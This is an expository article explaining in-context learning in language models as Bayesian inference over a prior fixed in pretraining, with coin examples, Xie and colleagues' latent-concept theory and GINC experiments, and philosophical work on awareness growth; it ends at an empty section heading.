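# In-context learning as Bayesian inference over a prior fixed in pretraining

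## In-context learning, Bayes' rule and closed hypothesis spaces

In-context learning is the change that examples or other text in a prompt produce in a language model's predictions while the model's weights stay the same. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) named the ability in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which presented GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. One of several explanations researchers have offered since is that the model performs Bayesian inference over a fixed list of possible tasks, using the prompt as evidence about which task is at hand. Training supplies the list and the initial probability of each task, and Bayes' rule updates those probabilities based on the prompt. If this explanation is right, the model can never arrive at a task that is not on the list.

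### Models, prompts and examples

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), an illustrative model given "So long and thanks for" assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and less to "your" and "that". To produce text, the model draws one token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and predicts again.

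The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. During pretraining, the network repeatedly predicts the next token in a very large body of text, and an optimization procedure adjusts the weights to give the actual next token more probability. The weights don't change after training ends. A user then supplies a prompt, which is text for the model to continue.

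*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt that contains two complete statements, "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", and then breaks off after "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish". The prompt doesn't name the task, and "born" or "a" would be just as grammatical, but the two earlier statements make a nationality the likely continuation.

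Prompts of this kind are called few-shot prompts. Brown and colleagues typically used 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit into the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 could process at once. In one test, the model had to remove random symbols from a word, and its accuracy rose with the number of examples, more steeply in larger models. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) points out that this learning does not persist once the prompt is gone, because the model's weights do not change.

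It was unclear from the start whether "learning" is the right word. Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its examples or only identified tasks from its training, and they suspected that the answer varied by task. Translation had to come from pretraining, but unscrambling words, or using a made-up word after seeing its definition, seemed to them more likely to be learned from the prompt. Jurafsky and Martin note that examples with wrong answers can still improve a model's performance, so a good part of the examples' value seems to lie in showing the task and the format. This favours identification, at least for familiar tasks.

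Bayesian inference is one of four theoretical approaches in a survey by Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), *The Mystery of In-Context Learning*. The other three are looking for circuits inside the network, studying which mathematical functions a model can fit from examples, and comparing in-context learning to gradient descent, the usual procedure for adjusting weights. These approaches only partly conflict. An explanation based on circuits concerns how a network computes its answer, while the Bayesian account mainly concerns which answer it gives, so both could be true of the same network.

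### Conditioning on evidence

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis $H$ after some evidence $E$ has come in:

$$P(H\mid E)=\frac{P(E\mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E)}$$

$P(H)$ is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. $P(H\mid E)$ is the posterior, its probability after the evidence. $P(E\mid H)$ is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Easwaran (2011), in *Bayesianism II*, reasonably calls this name confusing, since people speak of the likelihood of the hypothesis, not of the evidence. $P(E)$ is the probability of the evidence averaged over all the hypotheses, each weighted by its prior. It is the same for every hypothesis, and dividing by it makes the posteriors sum to one.

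*Bayesian Epistemology*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the same operation in a way that makes its limits clearer. Of the possibilities under consideration, those ruled out by the evidence get probability zero, and the probabilities of the rest are multiplied by a common factor so that they sum to one. The remaining possibilities therefore keep the same probabilities relative to one another. A surprising success can greatly raise a hypothesis's probability "unless it is zero to begin with", because multiplying zero by any factor leaves it at zero.

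The support of a prior is the set of hypotheses to which it gives positive probability. In a continuous family, where any single point has probability zero, the support is instead the set of points for which every neighbourhood has positive probability. Conditioning can shrink the support but cannot enlarge it.

To predict the next observation $x$, a Bayesian averages over the hypotheses that remain, each weighted by its posterior. The result is the posterior predictive:

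$$P(x\mid E)=\sum_H P(x\mid H,E)\,P(H\mid E)$$

Xie and colleagues apply this formula to prompts, with the prompt as evidence and an unobserved "concept" as the hypothesis.

### An agent with two coins

Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin: it lands heads with probability 0.3, or with probability 0.7. Each has prior probability one half. The agent then sees ten heads in a row. Each head is 7/3 times as probable under the second hypothesis as under the first, so each one multiplies the odds in favor of the second by 7/3.

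| Heads in a row | Odds for the 0.7 coin | Probability of the 0.7 coin | Predicted chance of heads next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 2.3 to 1 | 0.700 | 0.580 |
| 2 | 5.4 to 1 | 0.845 | 0.638 |
| 5 | 69 to 1 | 0.986 | 0.694 |
| 10 | about 4,780 to 1 | 0.9998 | 0.6999 |

The agent has learned quickly, but the last column is a weighted average of 0.3 and 0.7, so it is still below 0.7 after ten heads and would be even after a thousand.

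Now suppose the coin has two heads. Ten heads in a row were then certain, but the 0.7 coin produces such a run less than 3 percent of the time. Before the first toss, the agent gave the run a chance of only about 1.4 percent, which is a warning sign. But that figure is $P(E)$ in Bayes' rule, which is the denominator of both posteriors and so cancels out of the odds. Conditioning has no step that lowers confidence in the whole list when all its hypotheses fit poorly.

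This is misspecification, meaning that the true data source is not among the hypotheses considered. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) gives conditions under which the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses in the prior's support that are closest to the truth. Closeness here means Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of an observation's true probability to its probability under the hypothesis, averaged over data from the true source. For the two-headed coin, the divergence is $\ln(1/0.7)\approx 0.36$ from the 0.7 hypothesis and $\ln(1/0.3)\approx 1.20$ from the 0.3 hypothesis, so the agent ends up nearly certain of the 0.7 hypothesis even though both are false.

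The certainty can be arbitrary. If the same agent sees a hundred tosses of a fair coin, each tail cancels one head, so only the surplus matters, and 55 heads and 45 tails produce the same odds as ten straight heads, 4,780 to 1. A surplus at least that large, in either direction, occurs in more than a third of such runs. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) uses a similar pair of coins to show that a Bayesian who trusts the model may become strongly convinced that one coin is better when both are equally bad. If the true rate is 0.6 and one candidate is 0.8, the posterior still settles on 0.8, but takes longer than it would if 0.8 were true. So a high posterior shows that a hypothesis did better than the others on the list, but the hypothesis may still be badly wrong.

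Proofs that in-context learning finds the right task generally assume that this problem doesn't arise. Xie and colleagues require the concept behind the prompt to belong to the family of concepts in the prior. The corresponding theorem in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) requires the pretraining distribution to give the true task positive probability. These conditions are reasonable for a theorem, but they exclude the case of the two-headed coin.

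### Adding a coin to the list

Even a tiny prior probability for the two-headed coin would have changed the outcome. If that prior is one in a thousand and the other two coins split the rest evenly, then after ten heads the two-headed coin has a probability of about 7 percent, and the predicted probability of heads on the next toss is 0.72. After twenty heads, the figures are about 71 percent and 0.91. This is why statisticians recommend Cromwell's rule, which is to never give probability zero to anything that is not logically impossible, though one can follow it only for hypotheses one has thought of.

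A woman starts with the same two coins in mind as the first agent. After the tenth head, she asks herself for the first time whether both faces might be heads. She has seen no further tosses, but her list of hypotheses has grown. Bayes' rule can't give the new hypothesis a probability, because the rule needs an earlier probability as input and there was none. She had not considered the two-headed coin before, which is different from giving it probability zero. Bayesian theorists call such an addition awareness growth.

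The first agent redistributes probability within a closed hypothesis space, while the woman adds new hypotheses. Which does a language model resemble when it adapts to its prompt?

It is hard to tell from behaviour whether a learner has gained a new hypothesis or had it all along. The woman and the person with the one-in-a-thousand prior may both predict heads with a probability above 0.7, and an observer who sees only the predictions cannot tell which of them had the extra coin in mind from the start. Learning a new task doesn't settle the question either. A Bayesian who starts with a uniform prior over every rate between 0 and 1 can learn that a coin has a rate of 0.83 without having seen such a coin before. This is ordinary conditioning, because 0.83 was always in the prior's support. Learning a new task is therefore different from gaining a new hypothesis, and the contrast that Brown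 and colleagues drew between recognition and learning from scratch does not separate the two.

### From coins to prompts

The coin example applies to prompts with little change. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) describes a random process that generates prompts. The process picks a type of task, then a particular function of that type, such as a line with a certain slope and intercept. It draws inputs at random, applies the function, adds noise to the outputs, and joins the input-output pairs into a prompt. The function corresponds to the coin, and the pairs correspond to the tosses.

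Such pairs are exchangeable, meaning their joint probability does not depend on their order. The two-coin agent's tosses are also exchangeable. For example, a sequence of three heads and a tail has probability 0.061 whether the tail comes first or last. Exchangeable data need not be independent. Seeing one head raises the agent's predicted probability of heads on the next toss from 0.5 to 0.58, because it is evidence about which coin is being tossed. The tosses are independent only once the coin is known.

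The Bayesian prediction for an exchangeable prompt ignores the order of the examples. Wakayama and Suzuki add that this no longer holds when one example depends on another, as is common in ordinary prose. Xie and colleagues note that reordering the examples can change how well a real model performs. Whether this counts against the Bayesian account depends on whether the Bayesian predictor in question should treat the examples as exchangeable.

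### Three things called "the prior"

Writers on in-context learning use "the prior" to mean at least three things, so the claim that a model cannot get outside its prior is ambiguous.

The prior can mean the training task distribution, which is the set of tasks used in pretraining and how often each occurred. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses this sense when it says that the task prior determines what a model can infer from a few examples. There is good reason to expect this, because training rewards low average error over all the prompts that the distribution generates. Under squared error, the best guess for any one context is the average of the true answer over the tasks that could have produced that context, weighted by their posterior probabilities. The predictor that makes this guess in every context is the Bayesian predictor for the training task distribution. Training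 therefore favors Bayesian predictions without anyone programming Bayes' rule into the network. The book calls the outcome "amortized" inference because the network learns an input–output map once, during training, and then reuses it without going through the calculation.

The implicit prior is the distribution over tasks that the trained model's predictions imply. *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* gives the conditions under which it matches the pretraining distribution over tasks. The model must be arbitrarily powerful, trained to the optimum and free of generalization error. Xie and colleagues assume a perfect fit, so the two distributions are the same in their theory. Real training falls short of a perfect fit. Wakayama and Suzuki split a model's error into the uncertainty about the task that no predictor could remove and a "Bayes Gap", which measures how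 far the trained model is from the ideal predictor for its training distribution. A large gap could mean that the model behaves like a Bayesian with a different prior or that it doesn't behave like a Bayesian at all.

For large language models, the implicit prior is mostly unknown. *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026) identifies the inability to know or control this prior as a main obstacle to making in-context learning more Bayesian. It proposes training a transformer on tasks from many different priors and putting several whole datasets into the context so that the model can infer which prior applies. The prior over tasks then changes with the prompt, while training fixes the distribution over priors. A description of the prior as "fixed in pretraining" should therefore specify which of these two levels it refers to.

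"Prior" can also refer to the set of input–output maps that the architecture could express under some setting of the weights. The term is loose here because the set has no probabilities, but the set still imposes limits. For instance, the transformer that Wakayama and Suzuki analyse computes features of each example and takes their unweighted average. Reordering the examples doesn't change this average, so no amount of training could make the network's predictions depend on their order. The set is also far larger than what any one trained model can do, because a prompt changes the input but not the weights.

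Many disputes about in-context learning depend on which of these is meant. Suppose a network is pretrained on sequences of coin tosses, half from coins with a 0.3 probability of heads and half from coins with a 0.7 probability. It then sees ten heads in a row and predicts another with probability 0.92. Someone who equates the prior with the training task distribution will say that the network has done something conditioning cannot do. Someone else will point out that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over all rates would predict 11/12, or about 0.92, and conclude that the implicit prior was wider than the training data. A third person can observe that the architecture was able to express the answer, but this is true of any answer the network could give. The second reading is the one worth testing, but testing it requires estimating the prior from other data first, because the Bayesian account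 cannot fail if the only evidence for the wide prior is the prediction it is supposed to explain.

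## The claim that a model infers a latent concept from its prompt

Before GPT-3, Ortega, Wang and colleagues argued in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) that training a network with memory on many tasks favors Bayesian predictions. Xie and colleagues later applied the same reasoning to few-shot prompts, which complicate the argument because they look unlike the text a language model trains on.

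### Why log loss favors the posterior predictive

Each training sequence is generated by drawing a task $\theta$ with probability $P(\theta)$ and then drawing a sequence $x=(x_1,\dots,x_T)$ from that task. The network receives the sequence but not the task. It gives the sequence a probability $q(x)$, the product of the probabilities it assigns to the successive tokens. Training minimizes the log loss, $-\log q(x)$. A token to which the network assigns probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to this loss, and a token to which it assigns 0.01 adds 4.6.

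Since $\theta$ appears nowhere in the loss, the average loss depends only on how often each sequence occurs across all the tasks, $P(x)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)P(x\mid\theta)$:

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(x)]=-\sum_x P(x)\log q(x)=H(P)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,q)$$

$H(P)$ is the entropy of the data, which no predictor can reduce. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $q=P$. The loss is therefore lowest when the network assigns every sequence its probability under the mixture of tasks.

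A mixture may sound like a fixed average, but its predictions adapt to what has come before. Writing $x_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$, the mixture's prediction for the next token is

$$P(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\frac{P(x_{\le t})}{P(x_{<t})}=\sum_\theta P(x_t\mid\theta,x_{<t})\,P(\theta\mid x_{<t})$$

and the right-hand side is the posterior predictive. With the two coins from before, which land heads with probability 0.3 and 0.7, the mixture gives one head a probability of 0.5 and two heads in a row a probability of ½(0.09 + 0.49) = 0.29. The ratio is 0.58, the same number that Bayes' rule gave the agent after one head. A network that has learned how often each sequence occurs will output 0.58 at that point, whether or not it calculates anything like a posterior on the way. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) stresses that this adaptation happens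 in the network's activations alone, with the weights fixed.

The mixture also adapts quickly. For any task $\theta$, $P(x)$ is at least $P(\theta)P(x\mid\theta)$, so the mixture's total log loss exceeds that of a predictor given the task in advance by at most $\log(1/P(\theta))$, however long the sequence. For a task with a prior of one in a thousand, that is 6.9 nats. For a task outside the hypothesis space, the prior is zero and the bound is infinite, so it doesn't limit the extra loss.

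Ortega and colleagues tried this on coins of unknown bias, using a small LSTM, a type of recurrent network that processes one observation at a time and carries a memory state forward. They trained it on 100,000 sequences of ten tosses. With a uniform prior over biases, the Bayesian prediction after $t$ tosses with $h$ heads is $(h+1)/(t+2)$, so a perfect predictor needs to store only the two counts. When they plotted the trained network's memory states in two dimensions, the states formed a grid very like that of the possible counts.

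*Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) lists two conditions for all this. Some setting of the weights must produce the Bayesian predictions, and training must find it. There is also a less obvious limit, which becomes visible when one splits the divergence up by context:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,q)=\sum_t\sum_{x_{<t}}P(x_{<t})\;D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)$$

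An error in a given context adds to the training loss in proportion to how often that context occurs. Training therefore does almost nothing to correct predictions in rare contexts, and nothing in contexts that never occur. For this reason, Ortega and colleagues claim a match with Bayesian prediction only for the most probable sequences. They note that on other sequences, such as those longer than any in training, the predictions depend on how the network happens to generalize.

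The argument also doesn't establish what goes on inside the network. It uses only $P(x)$, and different lists of tasks can produce the same $P(x)$. In the extreme case, one can treat the whole mixture as a single complicated task. Ortega and colleagues are careful to say that such networks behave "as if" they had a probabilistic model.

### Networks trained on a chosen prior

*Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (Müller, Hollmann and colleagues, 2021) turned the argument into a practical method. Bayesian predictions are often too hard to calculate because the sum over hypotheses becomes an intractable integral. To avoid the integral, Müller and colleagues sample artificial datasets from a prior they choose, hide some of the outputs in each dataset, and train a transformer to predict the hidden outputs from the remaining input–output pairs. By the derivation above, lowering the loss brings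 the transformer's predictions closer to the posterior predictive for that prior. The trained network, which they call a prior-data fitted network, makes an approximate Bayesian prediction for a new dataset in a single pass.

They first used Gaussian processes, which are priors over functions with an exact solution, to check the network's accuracy. Its means and confidence intervals were nearly identical to the exact ones for datasets of up to 2,000 examples, and the match improved with more training. They then made the settings of the process, such as the smoothness of the functions, uncertain. The exact solution is not available in that case, but the network achieved a lower loss than two standard approximations and ran more than 200 times faster than the quicker of them.

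*Universal priors* (2026) includes a stricter check. It uses cases in which even the exact Bayesian estimator makes sizable errors, because on easy problems any sensible method would come close to the Bayesian answer. The transformer's distance from that estimator was small compared with the estimator's own errors. On inputs longer than those in training, the transformer's behavior better fitted an altered version of Bayes' rule, which raises the likelihood to some power before multiplying it by the prior. The transformer still weighed hypotheses by the evidence, but gave the evidence a different weight than Bayes' rule does.

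A transformer can learn to make Bayesian predictions when trained only to minimize log loss. Language models differ from Müller and colleagues' networks in two ways. First, nobody chooses a language model's prior or writes down the list of tasks. Second, a language model trains on ordinary documents and is then given a list of examples, whereas Müller and colleagues' networks receive the same kind of input in training and in use. Xie and colleagues address the second difference.

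### Documents from a mixture of hidden Markov models

A hidden Markov model generates text by moving through a series of hidden states. At each step, it moves to the next state according to fixed transition probabilities that depend only on the current state, and the new state emits a token. A reader sees only the tokens.

In Xie and colleagues' model of pretraining, a latent concept $\theta$ is a table of transition probabilities. To generate a document, one draws a concept from a prior and runs the hidden Markov model with that table until the document ends. The pretraining distribution is then a mixture of hidden Markov models, one for each concept. Because a document keeps its concept throughout, its opening is evidence about which transitions will be common later. A network that uses this evidence predicts the rest of the document better, so pretraining rewards inferring the concept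 even if no document looks like a prompt.

The nationality prompt about Einstein, Gandhi and Curie fits this scheme. Encyclopedia biographies often go from a name to a nationality and then to an occupation, and that pattern of transitions is a concept. The prompt repeats one part of it, the step from name to nationality.

Formally, a prompt consists of $n$ examples and a test input. Each example has $k$ tokens, the last of which is the output. All the examples share one concept $\theta^*$, the prompt concept. The first hidden state of each example comes from a separate starting distribution, so every example can begin with a name, for instance. The rest of the example is generated in the same way as pretraining text with concept $\theta^*$. A delimiter, such as a line break, separates one example from the next.

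Xie and colleagues assume that the network has learned the pretraining distribution $p$ exactly. Its answer to a prompt is then the posterior predictive:

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})=\int p(\text{output}\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\;p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})\,d\theta$$

If the posterior $p(\theta\mid\text{prompt})$ concentrates entirely on the concept $\theta^*$, the network answers as if it had been told that concept. It remains to prove that the posterior concentrates this way.

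### How the wrong concepts lose their weight

By Bayes' rule, the posterior of a concept is proportional to its prior times the probability it gives to the prompt. Dividing by the constant $p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta^*)$ changes none of the proportions and gives

$$p(\text{output}\mid\text{prompt})\;\propto\int p(\text{output}\mid\theta,\text{prompt})\;e^{\,n\,r_n(\theta)}\;p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

$$r_n(\theta)=\frac1n\log\frac{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta)}{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta^*)}$$

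The quantity $r_n(\theta)$ is the average log-likelihood ratio per example between $\theta$ and the true concept $\theta^*$, so it measures how much better or worse $\theta$ accounts for the prompt. For $\theta^*$, the ratio inside the logarithm is one, so $r_n$ is zero and the factor $e^{n r_n}$ stays at 1 for any number of examples. Data tend to be more probable under their own source than under any other, so for a wrong concept $r_n$ should approach a negative number $-c$. The factor then shrinks like $e^{-cn}$, and the wrong concept's contribution to the integral vanishes as $n$ grows.

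For the two coins, if the true rate is 0.7, $r_n$ for the other coin settles at about −0.34 per toss. After twenty tosses, the wrong coin's weight relative to the right one has typically fallen to about a thousandth of its original value.

With independent tosses, the proof would be complete. Few-shot examples are also independent, but under the pretraining distribution the prompt is one continuous document, and a very unlikely one. Biographies do not go from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Every transition between examples has low probability under the pretraining distribution, and a wrong concept might happen to make these transitions less improbable than the right one does. Bayesian inference would then count the prompt's formatting as evidence for the wrong concept.

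Xie and colleagues bound the damage with what they call the distinguishability condition. For every concept $\theta$ other than $\theta^*$,

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)\;>\;\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}$$

The left side adds up, over the $k$ tokens of an example, the average evidence each token gives for $\theta^*$ over $\theta$. The right side contains the largest distortions that can arise at the start of an example and at the delimiter that ends it. The start term is large if some hidden states rarely begin a document. The delimiter term is large if a transition to a delimiter is more probable under other concepts than under $\theta^*$. When the condition holds, $r_n$ has a negative limit for every wrong concept. As the number of examples grows, the network's most probable output then becomes the one most probable under the prompt concept, and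 no other predictor would make fewer errors.

Both sides of the inequality are measured per example, so adding examples cannot change whether it holds. Doubling the number of examples doubles both the evidence and the number of awkward joins. Longer examples do help, because each additional token can increase the left side without changing the right. Input tokens contribute as well as output tokens, so the examples can help identify the concept even without considering how inputs map to outputs.

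The theorem also assumes that the prompt's starting distribution is close to the one the concept would produce after a delimiter. The difference must be small relative to the margin by which the best answer beats the second best. The theorem further requires every transition to have positive probability under $\theta^*$, because otherwise a single odd join between examples could permanently rule out the right concept.

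Assumption 4 matters most for the question of a closed hypothesis space. It requires the prompt concept $\theta^*$ to be in the family $\Theta$ that the prior covers. If $\theta^*$ is outside $\Theta$, the integral has no term for it, and the weight goes to whichever concept in $\Theta$ makes the prompt most probable, as in the two-headed coin example.

Xie and colleagues suggest one way a model might handle an unseen concept. A concept could have two parts, semantics and syntax, and pretraining might include only some of the possible pairs. A network that had learned copying or reordering as general operations could then apply them to new content. If this works, the network's implicit prior covers more combinations than the training task distribution contained, though it would still be fixed in advance.

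### Concepts that lie close together

The distinguishability condition fails when concepts vary continuously, because some concepts are then so close to $\theta^*$ that each token provides very little evidence to tell them apart. Confusing such a concept with $\theta^*$ does little harm, because the two make nearly the same predictions.

Xie and colleagues prove a bound to this effect. In the limit of many examples, the error rate exceeds the best possible one by an amount that depends on

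$$\frac{\gamma\,(\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}})}{k-1}$$

with the worst case over the indistinguishable concepts in the numerator. The factor $\gamma$ compares the directions in which a small change of concept alters the predictions most and least. The bound is loose when some changes barely show in most tokens of an example but strongly affect the answer. A second version of the theorem drops the requirement of continuity and lets the length of the test input vary at random, so that the error is an average over positions.

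The paper describes the excess error as falling roughly as $1/k$, where $k$ is the length of each example. That seems too generous for long examples. The function that converts the divergence bound into an error rate behaves like a square root near zero, so the guarantee eventually improves only as $1/\sqrt{k}$. Both rates give the testable prediction that longer examples should help, even when the number of examples is fixed.

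"An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference" tests the theory on GPT-3 with LAMBADA, a benchmark in which a model completes a passage. The test passages had 200 to 300 characters. GPT-3 was right 69.8 percent of the time with five examples of about that length in the prompt, and 70.7 percent with five examples of 500 to 600 characters. Repeating the five short examples to make the prompt longer did not help (69.6 percent), while ten different short examples gave 71.4 percent. The theory predicts this pattern, but a gain of 0.9 points from longer examples, with only 47 candidate examples to draw from, is weak support.

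### The GINC experiments

It is hard to tell which concepts a model has seen in real pretraining data, so Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset called GINC (Generative In-Context learning). Each hidden state combines one of ten entities with one of ten properties, as "Einstein" combines with "nationality", and a fixed table gives the token for each of the 100 combinations. Entities change slowly within a document and properties change quickly. A concept is a table of transitions between properties. The dataset has five equally likely concepts and 1,000 training documents totaling about 10 million tokens.

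They trained transformers of three sizes and an LSTM on this data and gave them prompts with up to 64 examples, each 3 to 10 tokens long. The correct answer was the most probable token under the prompt concept, so a perfect predictor would score 100 percent. As the theory predicts, both kinds of network were more accurate when the prompt had more examples and when the examples were longer.

It did so in conditions where the theorem might well not apply. The prompts may have violated the assumption about the starting distribution, as the paper acknowledges. With 100 hidden states, the start term in the distinguishability condition is at least $\ln 100\approx 4.6$, so a three-token example would have to supply more than 1.5 per token to outweigh it, even before counting the delimiter term. The condition is sufficient for in-context learning but not necessary, and the bounds behind it are probably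 very conservative.

Three variations on the experiment, all with the smallest transformer and a vocabulary of 50 tokens, tested whether the concepts were responsible:

- With a single concept in pretraining, accuracy did not improve with more examples. A Bayesian who considers only one concept has nothing to learn about it from examples.
- With random transitions in the pretraining data, in-context learning failed, although the network had seen every possible pair of successive tokens. Variety in the data was therefore not enough without the concepts.
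- With prompts from five new random concepts, in-context learning failed as well.

One would expect the last result from a closed hypothesis space, but also from a network that learns poorly. This transformer reached only 60.2 percent on concepts from its training, and training on just five concepts puts little pressure on a network to learn anything more general. The failure shows that in-context learning can stay within the training concepts, but it doesn't show that in-context learning has to.

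Accuracy also depended on the order of the examples. Xie and colleagues tried all 24 orders of ten sets of four examples, and accuracy differed by 10 to 40 percentage points between orders of the same set. Exact Bayesian inference would also show some effect of order here, because the hidden state carries over from one example to the next. It is unknown whether that effect would be this large, since the experiments measured accuracy and did not compare the network's probabilities with the posterior predictive of the mixture. In a variant with twelve concepts and more predictable transitions, accuracy was lower with a few examples than with none, then recovered as more were added. Xie and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar format of the prompt lowers accuracy at first, much as GPT-3 does better without examples on some benchmarks.

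### Equal loss, unequal learning

The GINC result hardest to reconcile with the theory concerns the assumption that the network fits the pretraining distribution exactly. Each cell below gives the loss on held-out documents, then the accuracy with 64 examples of ten tokens each.

| Network | Parameters | Vocabulary 50 | Vocabulary 100 | Vocabulary 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 29 million | 1.50; 60.2% | 1.59; 67.4% | 1.45; 92.8% |
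| Transformer, 12 layers | 85 million | 1.33; 81.2% | 1.42; 84.6% | 1.28; 98.4% |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 115 million | 1.33; 84.7% | 1.43; 88.7% | 1.28; 98.1% |
| LSTM | 28 million | 1.35; 95.8% | 1.44; 95.8% | 1.31; 99.2% |

Xie and colleagues emphasize that the 16-layer transformer did better in context than the 12-layer one at the same loss, but the 95 percent intervals overlap (84.7 ± 3.4 against 81.2 ± 7.1) and the order reverses slightly with the largest vocabulary. The LSTM results are much stronger evidence that models with similar loss can differ in context. The LSTM had a third as many parameters as the 12-layer transformer and a slightly higher loss, yet it was almost 15 points more accurate with a vocabulary of 50. Part of this gap may be unrelated to inferring concepts, because a correct answer also requires working out the current hidden state, and Xie and colleagues think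 LSTMs may suit hidden Markov models particularly well.

Since these networks differ in in-context accuracy, their predictions must differ in some contexts. Those contexts must hardly affect the average loss, and few-shot prompts fit that description. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) proved a version of this for Xie and colleagues' model in *Position*. However small the tolerance, for every sufficiently long prompt there is a distribution whose divergence from the mixture is within that tolerance but which gives the wrong answer. This distribution is the mixture with the probabilities of the two most likely outputs swapped after prompts of this form. The swap raises the log loss very little because long prompts are so improbable.

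This distribution is artificial, and there is no particular reason to expect training to produce it. But the theorem shows that a model can have nearly the lowest possible loss without answering prompts as a Bayesian would. Something besides low loss must therefore explain why models that predict ordinary documents well also predict well on prompts. Reizinger and colleagues attribute this to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture and a training method to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

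They illustrate it with strings of a's followed by an equal number of b's. A transformer trained on such strings was given prompts that already broke the pattern, such as "abaa", and in 43.7 percent of cases it still completed them so that the whole string had as many a's as b's. Two other models, one trained with extra examples that encouraged this behavior and one with extra examples that discouraged it, reached the same test loss but balanced the letters at very different rates. Bayes' rule gives no rate to compare these with, because conditional probabilities are undefined when the prompt has probability zero.

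Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found a similar gap in models that fill in missing words. On artificial text for which the lowest possible loss was known, larger models did better on later tasks than smaller ones with almost the same loss, and models kept improving on those tasks with further training after the loss had stopped falling. The researchers measured this by training the models or a simple classifier on the tasks, so the results concern the networks' internal representations and are only indirect evidence about prompting. The results still make it less likely that the pattern in GINC was an accident of one small dataset.

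The Bayesian description could still be right, since a network might generalize from documents to prompts exactly as conditioning requires. But log loss alone doesn't guarantee this, so how well the description fits has to be measured, starting with experiments on regression tasks where the exact Bayesian prediction is known.

### Whether text has concepts of this kind

The log-loss argument works for any distribution over documents, but the theorem about prompts needs a mixture of hidden Markov models in which every document keeps one concept throughout. Ordinary documents change topic, quote one another and refer back to names from pages earlier, which a small set of hidden states cannot track. The mixture may also overstate how much few-shot prompts differ from training data, since real training data include quizzes, glossaries and tables, which resemble those prompts far more than GINC's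 documents do.

Researchers have not agreed on what a concept would be in a real language model, either. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists several definitions: the transition table, a topic that makes certain words more frequent, and a pattern of activations that carries information about a task. Mao, Liu and colleagues class Xie and colleagues' account as "skill recognition", in which a model selects a function it learned in pretraining, rather than "skill learning", in which it learns a new one from the prompt. They judge that the work on recognition rests on synthetic data or pure theory.

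The word "infers" is also ambiguous. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) distinguishes between predicting the output for a new input and recovering the rule that connects inputs to outputs, and examines how far success at prediction implies success at recovering the rule. Xie and colleagues' theorem concerns only prediction. A network that predicted exactly as the theorem describes would continue "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", but might still be unable to say that the task was to give nationalities.

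## What growing awareness means in Bayesian theory

The woman who thinks of a two-headed coin after ten heads faces what philosophers call the problem of new theories. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, trace this problem to the definition of conditioning. On learning that a proposition $A$ is true, an agent raises the probability of $A$ to 1 and leaves every probability conditional on $A$ unchanged. Neither step applies to a proposition to which she had assigned no probability.

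Her ten tosses don't help, because she has already seen them. They have probability 1, so conditioning on them again changes nothing. She could ask what she would believe now if she had considered the two-headed coin from the start, but then she has to make up a prior for it, and the answer depends heavily on her choice. Changing the prior from one in a thousand to one in a hundred raises the answer from about 7 percent to about 42 percent.

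### Expansion and refinement

Steele and Stefánsson use a cinema that shows one foreign film each evening to illustrate two ways in which awareness can grow. Someone wondering what is on considers two languages, French and German, and two genres, thriller and comedy, which makes four possibilities. Realizing that the film might also be a drama is an expansion, because her list had left that out. If she instead realizes that the dialogue might be easy or hard to follow, each of her four possibilities splits in two. This is a refinement, which only adds detail to her list.

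*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø 2010, published in the American Economic Review in 2013) derives both kinds of growing awareness from one construction. It defines a state of the world as a full specification of the consequence that each available act would have. Two acts and two consequences give 2² = 4 states. Adding a third consequence gives 3² = 9 states, including the original four. Adding a third act instead gives 2³ = 8 states, because each original state splits into two. Columbus could have listed sinking, turning back and reaching India, but discovering a new continent was a new consequence. The first artificial nuclear chain reaction was a new act, because it gave people another way to produce electricity and explosions, which they already knew about.

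Karni and Vierø also describe a change in which the agent can already describe a state, believes it impossible, and then learns that it is possible. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants out, and the water bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever. When people later understood the connection, the set of describable states stayed the same but the support grew, a change that conditioning can't make either.

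### Keeping the old ratios

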